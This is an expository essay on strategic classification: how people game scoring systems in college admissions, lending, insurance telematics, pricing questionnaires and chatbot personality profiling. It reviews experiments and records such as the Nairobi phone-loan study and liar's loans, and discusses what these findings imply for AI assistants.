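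Unlike the coaching subsidy, rewriting résumés with a language model costs applicants nothing. The method relies on the assumption that the model changes a résumé's style but not its facts. For a job that involves writing, it would also remove evidence of how well the applicant writes, which the employer needs. The models tested are now old, and which ones are cheap keeps changing, but the argument only requires that some applicants have better tools than others.

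### What qualified people pay

Accuracy figures don't include the effort or money people spend to get the right decision. Milli and colleagues call this the *social burden*, the average amount a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted. They count the full amount even if it is so high that the person would give up.

In the college example, suppose the qualified applicants' natural scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100. At a cut-off of 60, the burden averages $5 for the well-off and $10 for the poor. At 70, it averages $20 and $40. Raising the cut-off quadruples the burden on both groups and widens the gap between them from $5 to $20.

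Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. When people game a naive rule, a decision-maker can improve on its accuracy only by raising the threshold, which increases the burden on qualified people. Raising the threshold also widens the gap in burden between groups when one group has higher manipulation costs or, under mild conditions on costs, when everyone has the same costs but qualified members of one group tend to have worse cues. Milli and colleagues found this difference in cues in about 300,000 American credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They assumed the costs of raising a score, so the data support the claim about cues but do not measure the burden.

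Milli and colleagues conclude that the most accurate rule is often the wrong one to choose. For example, an aid organisation after a disaster cannot ignore gaming, because false claims use up scarce supplies. But the people who really need help would also find it hardest to prove their need, so Milli and colleagues recommend a threshold between one that ignores gaming and the most accurate one.

These calculations treat the effort as wasted. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that most work on strategic classification makes this assumption, while other research treats people's responses as real changes in behaviour. If coaching teaches students something useful, those who pay for it gain more than a place. Hu and colleagues argue that unequal access would still be a problem, and perhaps a worse one, because the resulting differences between groups would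 look deserved.

### Fairness constraints can backfire too

A company may try to prevent unequal results by training its decision rule to accept two groups at similar rates, or to make similar errors about both. In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) study what happens when people game such a rule. They assume everyone can game it equally well, so any unfairness they find comes from the rule and not from some people being able to game it more easily.

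Suppose the gap between two groups' admission rates is widest at a cut-off of 55 and shrinks as the cut-off moves away from 55 in either direction. The most accurate cut-off is 60, but a college uses 70 to narrow the gap. Applicants then learn to add 15 points each to their scores. A cut-off of 60 now admits people whose original scores were 45 or more, and a cut-off of 70 admits people whose original scores were 55 or more. The gap is therefore wider at 70 than at 60.

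The fair rule had narrowed the gap by excluding members of the advantaged group who were just above the old cut-off. These people are the closest to the new cut-off, so they are the first to get back in when gaming becomes possible. Estornell and colleagues prove that, for a rule based on one cue and under fairly common conditions on the data, some amount of gaming makes the fair rule less fair than the ordinary one if and only if the fair rule is stricter. In the example, the fair rule would still be fairer if everyone could add only 5 points.

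The researchers also simulated gaming on data about reoffending, law students and crime in American communities. When rules used several cues, the reversal was common in the law student and community data but infrequent in the reoffending data. They think this is partly because the best predictors of reoffending are less closely tied to race. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) describes a related problem. In its model, a firm that adjusted its thresholds for fairness without anticipating gaming set higher thresholds for the groups with more qualified people. This mainly pushed qualified people to game, and the firm accepted fewer qualified people than under its unfair policy.

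Equal acceptance rates don't guarantee equal manipulation costs either. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, point out that the cost to rejected people depends on how far below the threshold they are. Two groups can have the same rejection rate while one group's rejected members are much further below the threshold. Among lending rules that accepted black and white borrowers at nearly equal rates, the difference in average cost ranged from 12 credit-score points in black borrowers' favour to 30 points against them.

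They then used data on about 251,000 Californians to train rules that predicted who earned more than $50,000 while directly limiting this difference. They assumed that changing a cue was twice as hard for black people as for white people.

| Rule | Accuracy | Black minus white selection rate | Extra cost to black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | −11 points | 2.23 |
| Limits the cost difference | 82% | +24 points | 0.04 |

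A rule that only equalised selection rates reduced the extra cost to 1.12. The rule that limits the cost difference removed nearly all of the extra cost with a seemingly small loss of two points of accuracy, but it also selected black people at a much higher rate than white people. When costs are unequal, a company may have to choose between accepting groups at equal rates and making acceptance equally easy to reach. Keswani and Celis also let their lending rules use a separate threshold for each group, which Hu and colleagues consider impossible for most decision-makers, particularly when the law protects the group.

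### When gaming corrects an error

Unlike the rule discussed so far, rules are often wrong even about people who don't game them. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in a job application, which suggest carelessness among native speakers. A careful non-native speaker may make the same errors for another reason, so the employer underestimates her. If she used a grammar checker, it would correct the employer's guess about her.

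Keswani and Celis defend gaming as a form of recourse against wrong decisions. They cite studies in which social media platforms censored black activists' posts for mentioning race, so the activists changed words or posted screenshots instead. They also describe two people with the same income and debts who each receive a $1,200 stimulus cheque. One puts all of it towards a credit card debt, while the other puts half towards the debt and saves the rest. The first gets a better credit score, although both are arguably just as likely to repay a loan. The second could move her savings to the card and lose only the convenience of having cash.

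Gaming corrects errors overall only if the people the system misjudges can change the cue more easily than the people it judges correctly. The grammar checker may meet this condition, because careless applicants are less likely to bother with it. If everyone used one, the employer would learn nothing from errors and have no reason to mark non-native speakers down, but careful native speakers would lose a way to stand out.

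The effect of gaming on fairness also depends on how the decision-maker responds. In the college example, suppose the test understates poor students' ability, so that a poor student with a natural score of 40 is as able as a well-off one with 50. With a cut-off of 50 and no gaming, the college wrongly rejects poor students with scores from 40 to 50. If poor students can add 10 points by gaming, all of these students get in, which corrects the bias. But well-off students can add 20, so those with natural scores from 30 to 50 get in too. If the college raises the cut-off to 70 to keep them out, it rejects able poor students with natural scores from 40 to 60, twice the range it rejected without gaming.

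People also have to know which cue is wrong. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) models applicants who copy similar people the system has accepted, so one person's gaming depends on who else was accepted. A group with few accepted members would have fewer examples to copy, so the people most harmed by a biased rule would have a harder time correcting for it.

People who find it harder to adapt can make up some of the disadvantage by acting together. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) tested groups of users whose pictures an image classifier often mislabelled. The users pooled their queries to build an imitation of the classifier, then used it to find small alterations that pushed their pictures towards the correct label. People working alone needed up to 308 times as many queries for comparable results, and pooling could reduce the queries needed in groups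 as small as five to ten. In the economic models' terms, cooperation lowers manipulation costs for a group that would otherwise have high ones. However, the results concern only images, and people who wanted a wrong label could use the same technique.

*Fairness for the People, by the People* (Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) studies users who change the data a company learns from. For example, borrowers who have never had a loan could report their paid rent and utility bills as repaid loans. The loan records would be false, but they would show the lender that these borrowers pay their bills. In one demonstration, changing 66 records cut a standard measure of unfairness by more than 75% with almost no loss of accuracy. Changing too many made the system unfair to the majority instead. Ben-Dov and colleagues also prove that a minority acting alone cannot generally achieve perfect fairness.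 The method works only if the company retrains on the data users submit.

### Do these results apply to assistants?

In these models, one person's gaming can harm another for several reasons. Places may be limited, as with disaster aid. The company may have to keep its average payment constant, as the loan app did. Or it may respond to false claims by making its rule stricter. Hu and colleagues' model has no limit on places, so the harm to qualified poor applicants comes entirely from the stricter rule.

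An assistant's answers are not rationed in this way. If Marta falsely says she is a nurse and gets a more detailed answer about a drug, Daniel's answer stays the same. The assistant doesn't have to give him a worse one to keep some average constant, and its developer doesn't lose money when the assistant overestimates someone's education. The developer therefore lacks the main reasons a company would have to penalise honest people.

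This changes if false claims make the assistant less likely to accept later users' claims. Suppose a developer allows detailed answers about drugs only if at least 80% of the people who say they are nurses are telling the truth. If 90 real nurses use the assistant, the first 22 false claims harm no one else. The 23rd lowers the share of true claims to 79.6%, and all 90 nurses lose their detailed answers or have to prove their profession. Having to provide that proof is a social burden in Milli and colleagues' sense. It would weigh most on nurses who have trouble proving their profession, such as those with qualifications from abroad.

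A developer has a reason to set such a condition only when the answer could be dangerous to give to some people. A full explanation of a tenancy agreement is safe to give to anyone. If an assistant gives a shorter explanation to people who seem less educated, users can correct that error by writing in a more educated style, and this gives the developer no reason to become stricter.

It can still widen a gap, because someone who knows that style affects the answer can change theirs, while someone who doesn't know keeps getting the short version. Unlike in the college case, though, the second user is no worse off than before, and the developer can help him without taking anything from the first. The developer could give both users the full explanation and offer to simplify it. Estornell and colleagues' result gives this approach some support, since the reversal they found occurs only when a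 rule becomes fairer by becoming stricter.

Rationing becomes an issue again when an assistant handles scarce things, such as cheap seats on a flight or a charity's grant money. If the assistant steers discounts or aid towards users who seem poor, a wealthy user who poses as poor may take something from someone who needed it. The seller or charity may then demand proof of income, and the poor will have to supply it.

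## Experiments in which people tried to look different to a scoring system

Models of gaming usually assume that people know which cues matter and can change them. A company can rarely tell from its data whether this is true, because it sees only the cues people present, not those they would have presented without a reward. Experimenters can test the assumption by writing the rule themselves, choosing at random who sees it, and comparing what the groups do.

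### Phone owners in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues tested their linear model on real people in 2019 and early 2020. They built a smartphone app that imitated the loan apps popular in Kenya, and 1,557 people in Nairobi installed it. It ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones, including calls, texts, battery levels and location. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to the traits the app inferred, such as income or intelligence.

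Participants received a new "challenge" every Wednesday and a payment by mobile money a week later. In some weeks the payment was fixed, so the researchers could record natural behaviour. In others the app rewarded a single behaviour, for example paying 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. Because the researchers chose the behaviour and the reward at random, they could estimate each cue's manipulation cost, the c in the linear model.

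By these estimates, a reward of one cent per action would lead an average person to send about 30 more texts a week, make two more calls, or receive one more call. People found it harder to change how many different people texted them, and they could barely change the average length of their calls. Rewarding one behaviour sometimes changed another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, possibly to ask friends to ring them.

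Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change a cue about twice as easily as someone at the 10th, a much smaller gap than the tenfold one the researchers had assumed in their simulation of retraining. People who rated their own technical skills as advanced found gaming only 9% easier on average, so a lender could not have picked out the people who were good at gaming by asking about their skills.

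### With and without the formula

In the final weeks, the app offered rewards for resembling a certain kind of person. One challenge promised up to 1,000 shillings if the app "guesses you are a high-income earner". Some participants saw only this. Others also saw the formula in plain words, with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts.

The ordinary formula for income started at 301 shillings, added 0.63 for each call a person made, subtracted 0.40 for each text they sent and added 0.07 for each text they received. Björkegren and colleagues report that people who had not seen the formula made 4.7 fewer calls and sent 12.5 more texts than in fixed-payment weeks, and both changes lowered their pay. People who had seen it made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts. None of these changes is statistically significant. Even if the averages are right,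 gaming added only about 15 cents to an average payment of $3.34.

The results are more convincing across all the challenges together, which also covered traits such as intelligence and marital status. For each cue in each formula, the researchers estimated how much people's average behaviour had changed. Without the formula, 38.5% of these changes went in the direction the app rewarded, compared with 75.4% with it.

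These figures are shares of estimated changes, not of people, and many of the changes could be due to chance. But the statistically significant ones show the same reversal. Without the formula, 21.1% of all estimates were significant and in the wrong direction, while 14.0% were significant and in the right direction. With the formula, 3.5% were significant in the wrong direction and 16.7% in the right direction. So people without the formula did try to respond, but they seem to have misjudged how a high earner or a clever person uses a phone.

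### The cost of showing people the rule

To find out how much gaming harmed the predictions, the researchers compared what the app paid each person with what it should have paid given that person's actual trait. The typical error, across all the challenges, was:

| Formula | Hidden from participants | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

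Showing people the ordinary formula raised its error by 23%. If a company instead published a strategy-robust formula, which is designed on the assumption that people will game it, the error would be 9.3% higher than with a secret ordinary formula and 11% higher than with a secret strategy-robust one. A company can therefore avoid more than half of the increase in error from publishing its formula by making it strategy-robust.

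The 23% is probably higher than it would be for a typical set of formulas. Each formula used at most three cues, so that people could read it on a small screen. Björkegren and colleagues also write in their 2026 appendix that they chose traits partly because the ordinary and strategy-robust formulas for them differed, which favours formulas that are easy to game. For income alone, when people could see the formula, the errors were $3.68 with the ordinary formula and $3.48 with the strategy-robust one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

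The formulas also predicted poorly in the first place. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error only about 1% larger than the income formula's. A lender with better predictions has more accuracy to lose, so the Nairobi percentages are not a good estimate of how much accuracy a bank would lose by disclosing its formula.

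People's attempts to look different reduced the ordinary formula's accuracy less than the researchers' model of behaviour predicted. Once people had seen the formula, its error was $4.64, far below the predicted $7.78. The model's prediction for the strategy-robust formula, $4.02, was much closer to the actual error. Models that assume everyone responds fully to the rule may therefore exaggerate how badly an ordinary rule does.

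Cofone and Strandburg think people can game an algorithm only in a narrow range of situations. The Nairobi experiment falls well within that range because participants had the exact weights, a calculator and cues they controlled. It is a good reason to be careful about publishing a short formula, but only weak evidence against publishing a general description of a complicated system.

### Prices based on attitudes to risk or taste in films

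Most people never see the scoring formula, so they have to guess from the questions which answers will help them. Some questions make this much easier than others. Bó and colleagues tested this using a model that set the price of a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5.

The researchers first collected 804 responses from Americans who had no reason to lie, and recorded the most each person would pay for the ticket. Each person also filled in two questionnaires. One was about attitudes to risk, like those that banks and insurers use, and asked, for example, what the person would do if an investment lost 14% of its value. The other asked them to rate ten film genres. The researchers trained one pricing model on each questionnaire.

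Then 302 new participants filled in the questionnaire on risk, and 301 others filled in the one on films. They knew that a statistical model built from real people's answers would set their price, but they knew nothing about how it worked. The model set each person's price for the ticket at £1.09, £1.85 or £2.09.

Compared with the first sample, people in the risk group answered seven of the ten questions differently, while people in the film group differed on only two of the ten ratings. Knowing that a lottery ticket was on offer could have caused some of these differences, so the researchers later recruited about 150 more people per questionnaire and told them that their answers would not affect the price. Compared with these people, the risk group still answered four questions differently, but none of the film group's ratings differed.

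By claiming to be more cautious, the risk group lowered the model's estimate of what they would pay by about 9p on average. The film group didn't lower it at all, and the model set their prices about 9p higher than the risk group's. The risk group also exaggerated how much they expected their incomes to grow. This was a mistake, because people in the first sample who expected more growth tended to pay more for the ticket, but it did no harm because the final model happened to leave that question out.

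The film ratings were almost as useful to the seller as the answers about risk. The film model explained 11.4% of the variation in what people would pay, compared with 13.8% for the risk model, and a liking for crime films was more closely related to willingness to pay than any single answer about risk. But people could not see which film ratings to change or in which direction. Bó and colleagues note that some may have changed their ratings at random, which a comparison of averages would mostly miss.

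Someone looking at the furniture shop's order form is in much the same position as the film group. Few customers would guess that their email provider counts against them, and those who suspected it might not know which provider was better.

### Fewer people paid for privacy when they needed it more

After the questionnaire, but before seeing a price, participants could pay 10p to hide their answers from the seller and get the standard price of £1.85. After the fee, this saved 14p for anyone whose personal price would have been £2.09.

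In the risk group, 31.1% of people bought privacy, compared with 23.2% in the film group. Bó and colleagues had expected more people to buy it in the film group, because people who cannot tell how a model works have good reason to avoid it.

The film group's choices were also much worse. Of the people in the risk group who kept their answers visible, 67% were right to do so, meaning the model did not give them the highest price. In the film group, only 24% were right, and the other 76% faced a price of £2.09 that they could have avoided.

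Bó and colleagues offer three explanations. People may have overestimated their ability to game the film questionnaire. They may have thought that film ratings could not affect a price much, so they had nothing to hide. Or they may have bought privacy because the answers about risk felt more personal, even though the researchers could still see those answers. People in the later groups rated the risk questions 3.5 out of 10 for sensitivity and the film questions 1.6.

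The researchers find the second explanation the most realistic. It also has the most worrying consequence, because a privacy setting protects people only if they recognise that their data are worth protecting. If people judge this by whether a question sounds relevant, they will leave the obscure cues unprotected, and these are also the cues they are worst at gaming.

Bó and colleagues describe an experiment by Hillenbrand and Hippel (2019) in which buyers knew that a seller could learn from their searches and charge them more. Buyers could try for a lower price, but they risked ending up with a product that suited them less well.

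### Hiding facts without lying

People who don't want to lie can still withhold information. In *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms*, Hagenbach and Salas (2025) had 970 people answer six questions, about their gender, marital status, children, music listening, favourite ice cream flavour and support for nuclear power. In each of four rounds, participants tried to stop an algorithm from guessing one of their answers. They could hide any of the six answers for 20p each, but they could not lie. They also lost £2 multiplied by the probability that the algorithm assigned to the true answer.

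The algorithm had learned from about 500 other people which answers tend to go together. Suppose that half of all people are married, and that three-quarters of married people have children but only a quarter of unmarried people do. If a married mother hides only her marriage, the algorithm estimates a 75% chance that she is married, which costs her £1.50. If she also pays 20p to hide that she has children, the estimate drops to 50%, which costs her £1.

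An unmarried mother who wants to hide her marital status does best to leave her children visible. The algorithm then estimates only a 25% chance that she is unmarried, so true information misleads it. The best strategy therefore depends on whether a person fits the usual pattern.

Participants found the best strategy in only 34% of rounds. In a fifth of rounds, they left visible the answer they were supposed to protect. Those who had taken a statistics course did about five percentage points better.

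Hagenbach and Salas also told half the participants that the algorithm used correlations between answers, and gave an example. They expected this to help, but it made people play worse. Those given the explanation played optimally in 31% of rounds, compared with 37% for those without it. Much of the difference came from questions where there was no correlation to find. When the algorithm was guessing someone's favourite ice cream, the best move was to hide only that answer. Half of the people without the explanation did this, compared with 37% of those who had it. Hagenbach and Salas think the explanation led more people to look for correlations that did not exist, and so to hide facts that made no difference.

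The explanation helped some people when the correlation was real but hard to see. Men were more likely than women to support nuclear power, and the explanation raised the share of participants who spotted this from 21% to 32%. More of them then hid their gender. Hiding it was the right choice for a man who supported nuclear power but the wrong one for a woman who did, because revealing her gender would have misled the algorithm.

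In Nairobi, by contrast, people who were told about the rule usually changed their behaviour in the right direction, probably because they received the exact weights, while Hagenbach and Salas's participants received only a general account of the method. European data protection law requires organisations to explain clearly how they process people's data, and its designers assume that informed people will manage their data in their own interest. A general explanation may not be enough for this, because people would need to know which of their details matter and in which direction.

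### Guessing what an AI assessor rewards

People who know nothing about a particular system may fall back on their ideas about AI in general. Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse ran twelve studies of this with more than 13,000 participants, and found that people behave systematically differently when they think an AI is assessing them. They named this the *AI assessment effect*. The University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) summarises the studies.

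According to the Rotterdam School of Management (2025), people emphasize their analytical side and downplay their intuition because they expect an AI to reward analysis above all. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) attributes this expectation to a common assumption that machines process facts and numbers rationally and lack emotional intelligence.

That assumption no longer holds in general. A language model can assess a letter's tone as well as its facts, and an employer can instruct it to look for warmth or imagination. An applicant who hides those qualities would then lower her own score. The assumption is still right about some systems, since some employers do look for analytical people. Goergen and colleagues found that people adapt to what they assume about AI, which may or may not match the rule used to score them.

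If a company replaces a human recruiter with software, applicants start to describe themselves differently. Even if they gain nothing by it, the company may wrongly conclude that it is attracting a different kind of person. The change could also favour applicants who share the employer's idea of what the software rewards.

In a field experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), cited by Bó and colleagues, job candidates tried to manipulate their answers to a survey of behavioural traits used in algorithmic hiring. Because a survey shows candidates what the employer is asking about, they have more information to guide their answers than people whose personality is inferred from ordinary conversation.

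### Trying to trick a chatbot

In *How to Trick AI* (2020), Völkel, Häuslschmid and colleagues had 21 people try to mislead Juji, a commercial chatbot that estimates five personality traits from a person's writing. Participants first spent about 45 minutes chatting with it naturally about a faulty smartphone, a holiday booking and a new backpack. They then repeated the conversations while trying to disguise their personality, with a €50 prize for the person whose two profiles differed most.

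Between them, participants named 41 things that might affect the profile or ways of distorting it, from punctuation and swear words to typing speed and pretending to be someone else. On average, each person suggested about ten and used five. Some of these ideas could not have worked. For instance, twelve people thought that how long they took to reply might matter, but the chatbot did not analyse it.

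People's scores on each trait changed by an average of 7.6 to 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It is hard to say how much of this was skill, because nobody repeated the conversation without trying to disguise themselves, and scores might have changed nearly as much anyway. The second conversations were also shorter, averaging 577 words compared with 717, and Juji needs about 1,000 for a reliable profile. The averages for four of the five traits barely changed, because some people's scores rose while others' fell. Average conscientiousness fell from 40 to 34, which would fit with people deliberately writing carelessly, though the study did not test this.

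The original profiles were also doubtful, because Juji gave all the participants high scores for extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and its scores did not correlate significantly with those from a standard personality questionnaire. A person can change a score like that without hiding anything true about themselves. The score could still do harm, since an employer might act on it.

The interviews give a better idea of who would bother to use such tricks. Eleven of the 21 interviewees said they would use them in a job interview or at work, but only three mentioned customer service. Ten said that tricking a system was too exhausting. One said it would be impractical with Amazon's assistant Alexa, because the participant needed something from it. Marta has the same reason to be honest with an assistant that really works for her.

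### Listeners who train their recommendations

People also change their behaviour so that a system will serve them better. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and had 750 people use it for two listening sessions. The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that their behaviour would be used to study people's musical preferences.

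Before the second session, each person read one of three descriptions of how the system learned what people liked. People told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people told that it relied mainly on how long they listened to each song. The researchers controlled which songs people heard, so the difference came from what people believed about the system, not from its recommendations.

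People who expected recommendations of their own behaved differently on almost every measure from those who did not. Cen and colleagues take this as evidence that most of the change came from participants trying to get better recommendations, rather than doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The changes were not confined to the most active listeners, and they appeared even among older participants, who might have been expected to use the player without trying to influence it.

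In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants clearly described doing similar things on the platforms they normally use. Some browsed in private mode, and some kept separate accounts for different moods. Others ignored songs they liked because they did not want to hear too many similar ones.

Users who press "like" more often because the system counts likes are gaming it, but they need not be misrepresenting anything, since they may just be making a true preference easier to detect. A listener who ignores a song they enjoy gives the system a false cue, but does so to get recommendations that suit them better. An AI assistant would misread such a user if it took every cue at face value or if it treated every strategic cue as deceit.

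This kind of gaming is also easier to learn than the kind Bó and colleagues studied. A listener knows which songs they want and soon hears whether the recommendations have improved, whereas a shopper who sees one price can't tell what the price would have been with different answers.

### From experiments to everyday life

These results are persuasive because participants were randomly assigned. The Nairobi phone owners who saw the formula and those who did not were alike on average, so seeing the formula explains why their behaviour differed. Experiments can also separate trying to game a system from succeeding at it.

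These experiments are a poor guide to how often people game systems when no researcher is involved. In all of them, researchers told participants that a system would use their behaviour, and in most they also offered a reward for responding to it. Outside an experiment, many people never learn that a shop or lender is drawing conclusions from their phone. A larger share of people are therefore likely to change their answers when someone has pointed out the incentive than would think of it themselves.

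The rewards also differ. The risk group in Bó and colleagues' study saved a few pence, while a loan or a job can be worth thousands of pounds, which should make people try harder. But a borrower who lies about her income may be committing fraud, a risk the participants didn't face and one that should discourage lying. Because these differences have opposite effects, nobody can correct the laboratory figures just by scaling them up or down.

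People probably get better at gaming a scoring system over time. Hagenbach and Salas's participants improved by about two percentage points with each round, even though they never found out what the algorithm had guessed. A borrower who applies to the same app every month does see each decision, and can compare results with friends. If one of them works out the rule, the others can follow it without understanding why it works, so an obscure cue becomes as easy to game as an obvious one.

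## What insurers' and lenders' records show

Company records cover decisions about mortgages and car insurance prices, which have higher stakes than the decisions in the experiments. To tell whether a cue in these records was false, researchers need a second measurement, such as a driver's accidents after a tracking device is removed, or the incomes of similar borrowers who had to show a payslip.

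### Drivers who let their insurer watch

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a large American car insurer that offered new customers a device to plug into their cars. For up to six months, the device recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking. Drivers got an average discount of 4.6% for signing up. Their later premiums depended on their driving score and were about 7% lower on average than those of other customers. Drivers knew what the device measured but not how the insurer turned it into a price. The records cover more than a million people in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

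Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's claims during and after monitoring, and subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period. They counted only liability claims, because drivers can often choose not to report a crash involving nobody else. Liability claims arise when a driver is at least partly at fault in an accident involving someone else. Monitored drivers made 23% fewer claims in the half-year with the device than afterwards. The average driver was monitored for only 142 days, so the researchers estimate that a full six months of monitoring would have reduced claims by about 30%.

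The programme also attracted safer drivers. In the first half-year, monitored drivers made about 14 fewer claims per 1,000 people than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. About nine of those 14 came from people driving more carefully while monitored, and the other five from safer drivers signing up.

Drivers actually became safer while the device was in use, with fewer crashes, but claims rose once it was gone. Jin and Vasserman found no sign that drivers had learned lasting habits. They could not tell how much of the change came from the discount and how much from being watched.

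If a driver brakes gently for five months while she is monitored and then stops, the insurer will overestimate how safe she will be next year. Yet the scores still helped predict claims. After monitoring ended, the fifth of drivers with the best scores had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the fifth with the worst scores had 40% more. This is probably because drivers improved by similar amounts. Jin and Vasserman found no systematic differences in improvement by drivers' characteristics or choice of cover. This fits the linear model, in which gaming leaves the ranking intact when everyone can do it equally well. Unlike the extra phone calls in that model, which were wasted effort, the more careful driving prevented accidents and accounted for about two-thirds of the programme's estimated benefit of $13 per driver per year.

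These results come from volunteers, and people who declined may be less able to change how they drive. The insurer also could not be sure that a good score meant good driving. Some customers received the best possible score, zero, because they kept the device plugged in long enough but never drove the car.

### Why refusing was cheap

Drivers who expected a bad score could refuse monitoring instead of faking a good one. But in theory, if an insurer assumes that everyone who refuses is a bad driver and charges them more, the safest of them would sign up to avoid the higher price. The remaining group would then be riskier, so its price would rise again and more drivers would sign up, until only the worst still refused.

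That did not happen here. Only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme, and the insurer did not raise prices for the rest, mainly because some state regulators disliked price increases. Customers could also leave without penalty during a two-month grace period, when the insurer told them what discount to expect. Of those who started, 27% did not finish, and nearly all of them left during that period.

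Many safe drivers also refused monitoring. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would give up $93 to avoid it, which may reflect concern about privacy, the effort of driving carefully or inconvenience. Refusal is therefore not proof of dangerous driving.

Safe drivers who let an insurer monitor them may not receive the full benefit. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) explains that competing insurers cannot see the monitoring scores, so the monitoring company can undercut them while still charging a safe driver well above what she costs to insure.

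### Incomes that nobody checked

During the American housing boom of the 2000s, many lenders let borrowers state their income without proving it. People in the industry called these mortgages liar's loans. *Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) uses the records of all 721,767 loans that a large bank funded between January 2004 and February 2008. About 70% of the loans had reduced documentation or none.

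The first hint of lying was that, among borrowers who had not documented their income, those who stated higher incomes were more likely to fall behind on payments than otherwise similar borrowers. Higher earners were less likely to fall behind among borrowers who had documented their income.

Jiang and colleagues then estimated the size of the exaggeration. Using the documented loans, they worked out how income varied with credit score, age, sex, race, neighbourhood and year. They used this formula to predict incomes for the undocumented loans and compared them with the stated ones. On average, borrowers stated 28.7% more than predicted, or $1,830 a month. The median exaggeration was 20%.

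This method assumes that borrowers who avoid documentation do not really earn more than similar borrowers who provide it. This assumption is plausible for employees, because proof of a high salary could get them better terms. It is less plausible for self-employed people, whose incomes are often hard to document, so the researchers left them out.

The formula explained only 6.9% of the variation in documented incomes, so it can't be used to identify individual liars. Someone who stated far more than predicted may just have been well paid. Jiang and colleagues therefore looked at what happened to the loans. The table shows how much the chance of falling behind changed when each part of a borrower's stated income rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much borrowers typically differ.

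| Who arranged the undocumented loan | Predicted income | Stated income above the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The bank itself | −5.3 points | +1.0 point |
| A broker with long-term ties to the bank | −2.9 points | +3.0 points |
| An independent broker | −3.3 points | +4.0 points |

Income above the predicted amount was associated with slightly fewer missed payments in the documented loans but more in the undocumented loans. Since real extra income should make repayment easier, this is good evidence that much of the extra income reported for the undocumented loans did not exist.

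Much of the harm came from the larger loans that exaggeration made possible. When Jiang and colleagues compared borrowers with the same loan terms, the effect for independent brokers fell from 4.0 points to 1.4. A false income can therefore hurt the borrower too, by getting her a loan she cannot repay. The bank charged only 0.08 to 0.30 percentage points more interest on undocumented loans, and they found little evidence that this covered the extra risk.

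### Suspiciously round savings

People also misreported their assets. In *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, Garmaise (2015) found that significantly more mortgage borrowers reported assets just above round numbers, such as $100,000, than just below them. If everyone reported honestly, the two groups should be about the same size. Borrowers just above the round numbers were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their loans, in a sample where 20% of borrowers did. Where nobody had verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points.

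A lender could use this pattern to treat figures just above a round number, such as $101,000, with suspicion, though some applicants really do have that amount. Garmaise found that a risk model with such cues identified more bad loans but also misclassified some safe ones. If lenders announced the rule, a liar could easily write $107,000 instead, while an honest applicant with $101,000 would have to prove it or accept the suspicion.

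Misreporting was most common in areas with low financial literacy or weak community ties. Writing a larger number on a form takes little skill, and everyone knows which direction will help, so knowledge may matter less here than it does in many of the economic models. Need also matters, since someone who already earns enough to qualify has no reason to lie. Jiang and colleagues found that borrowers with lower predicted incomes tended to exaggerate by a larger percentage. The people who find it hardest to alter an obscure cue may therefore be the most likely to lie when it is obvious which answer will help.

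### What the tax records revealed

A lender cannot tell from its own files whether applicants across a whole neighbourhood are exaggerating their incomes. *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion* (Mian and Sufi, 2015) compares the incomes on home buyers' mortgage applications with those that residents of the same postal areas reported to the tax authority. Its main example is Englewood and Garfield Park, two of the poorest parts of Chicago.

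| Yearly income growth, 2002 to 2005 | On mortgage applications | On tax returns |
|---|---|---|
| Englewood and Garfield Park | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Rest of Chicago | 4.3% | 4.0% |

Tax returns have their own bias, because people benefit from looking poorer to the tax authority. But Mian and Sufi compared growth rates, so the bias cancels out if people understate their incomes by the same percentage every year.

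Adelino, Schoar and Severino had recently proposed the innocent explanation that people with fast-growing incomes might have been buying homes in poor neighbourhoods. Mian and Sufi, who were defending their own earlier work on the housing boom, tested this by tracking such neighbourhoods across the country. If richer people had moved in, the areas should have become richer. Instead, in areas with large gaps between the two measures, incomes grew more slowly, the number of high earners fell relative to other areas, and poverty and defaults rose. Newcomers to these areas had no better credit scores than existing residents.

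Timing also supports their explanation. Between 1991 and 2007, the two measures of income growth usually moved together across areas. The link disappeared only from 2002 to 2005, and only where lenders sold few of their mortgages to government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae. This was where reduced documentation was most common. The evidence for widespread overstatement is strong, though it doesn't show which applications were false.

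### Who told the lie

Borrowers were not always responsible for false incomes on their mortgage applications. Lenders mostly paid independent brokers by the volume of loans they arranged, which gave brokers a reason to exaggerate borrowers' incomes or encourage borrowers to do so. Mian and Sufi cite cases in which brokers or lenders may have changed borrowers' incomes without their knowledge. At one branch of the lender Ameriquest, employees used scissors, tape and a photocopier to put the names of low earners on other people's tax forms. In 2011, the Federal Reserve fined Wells Fargo $85 million for conduct that included employees falsifying incomes.

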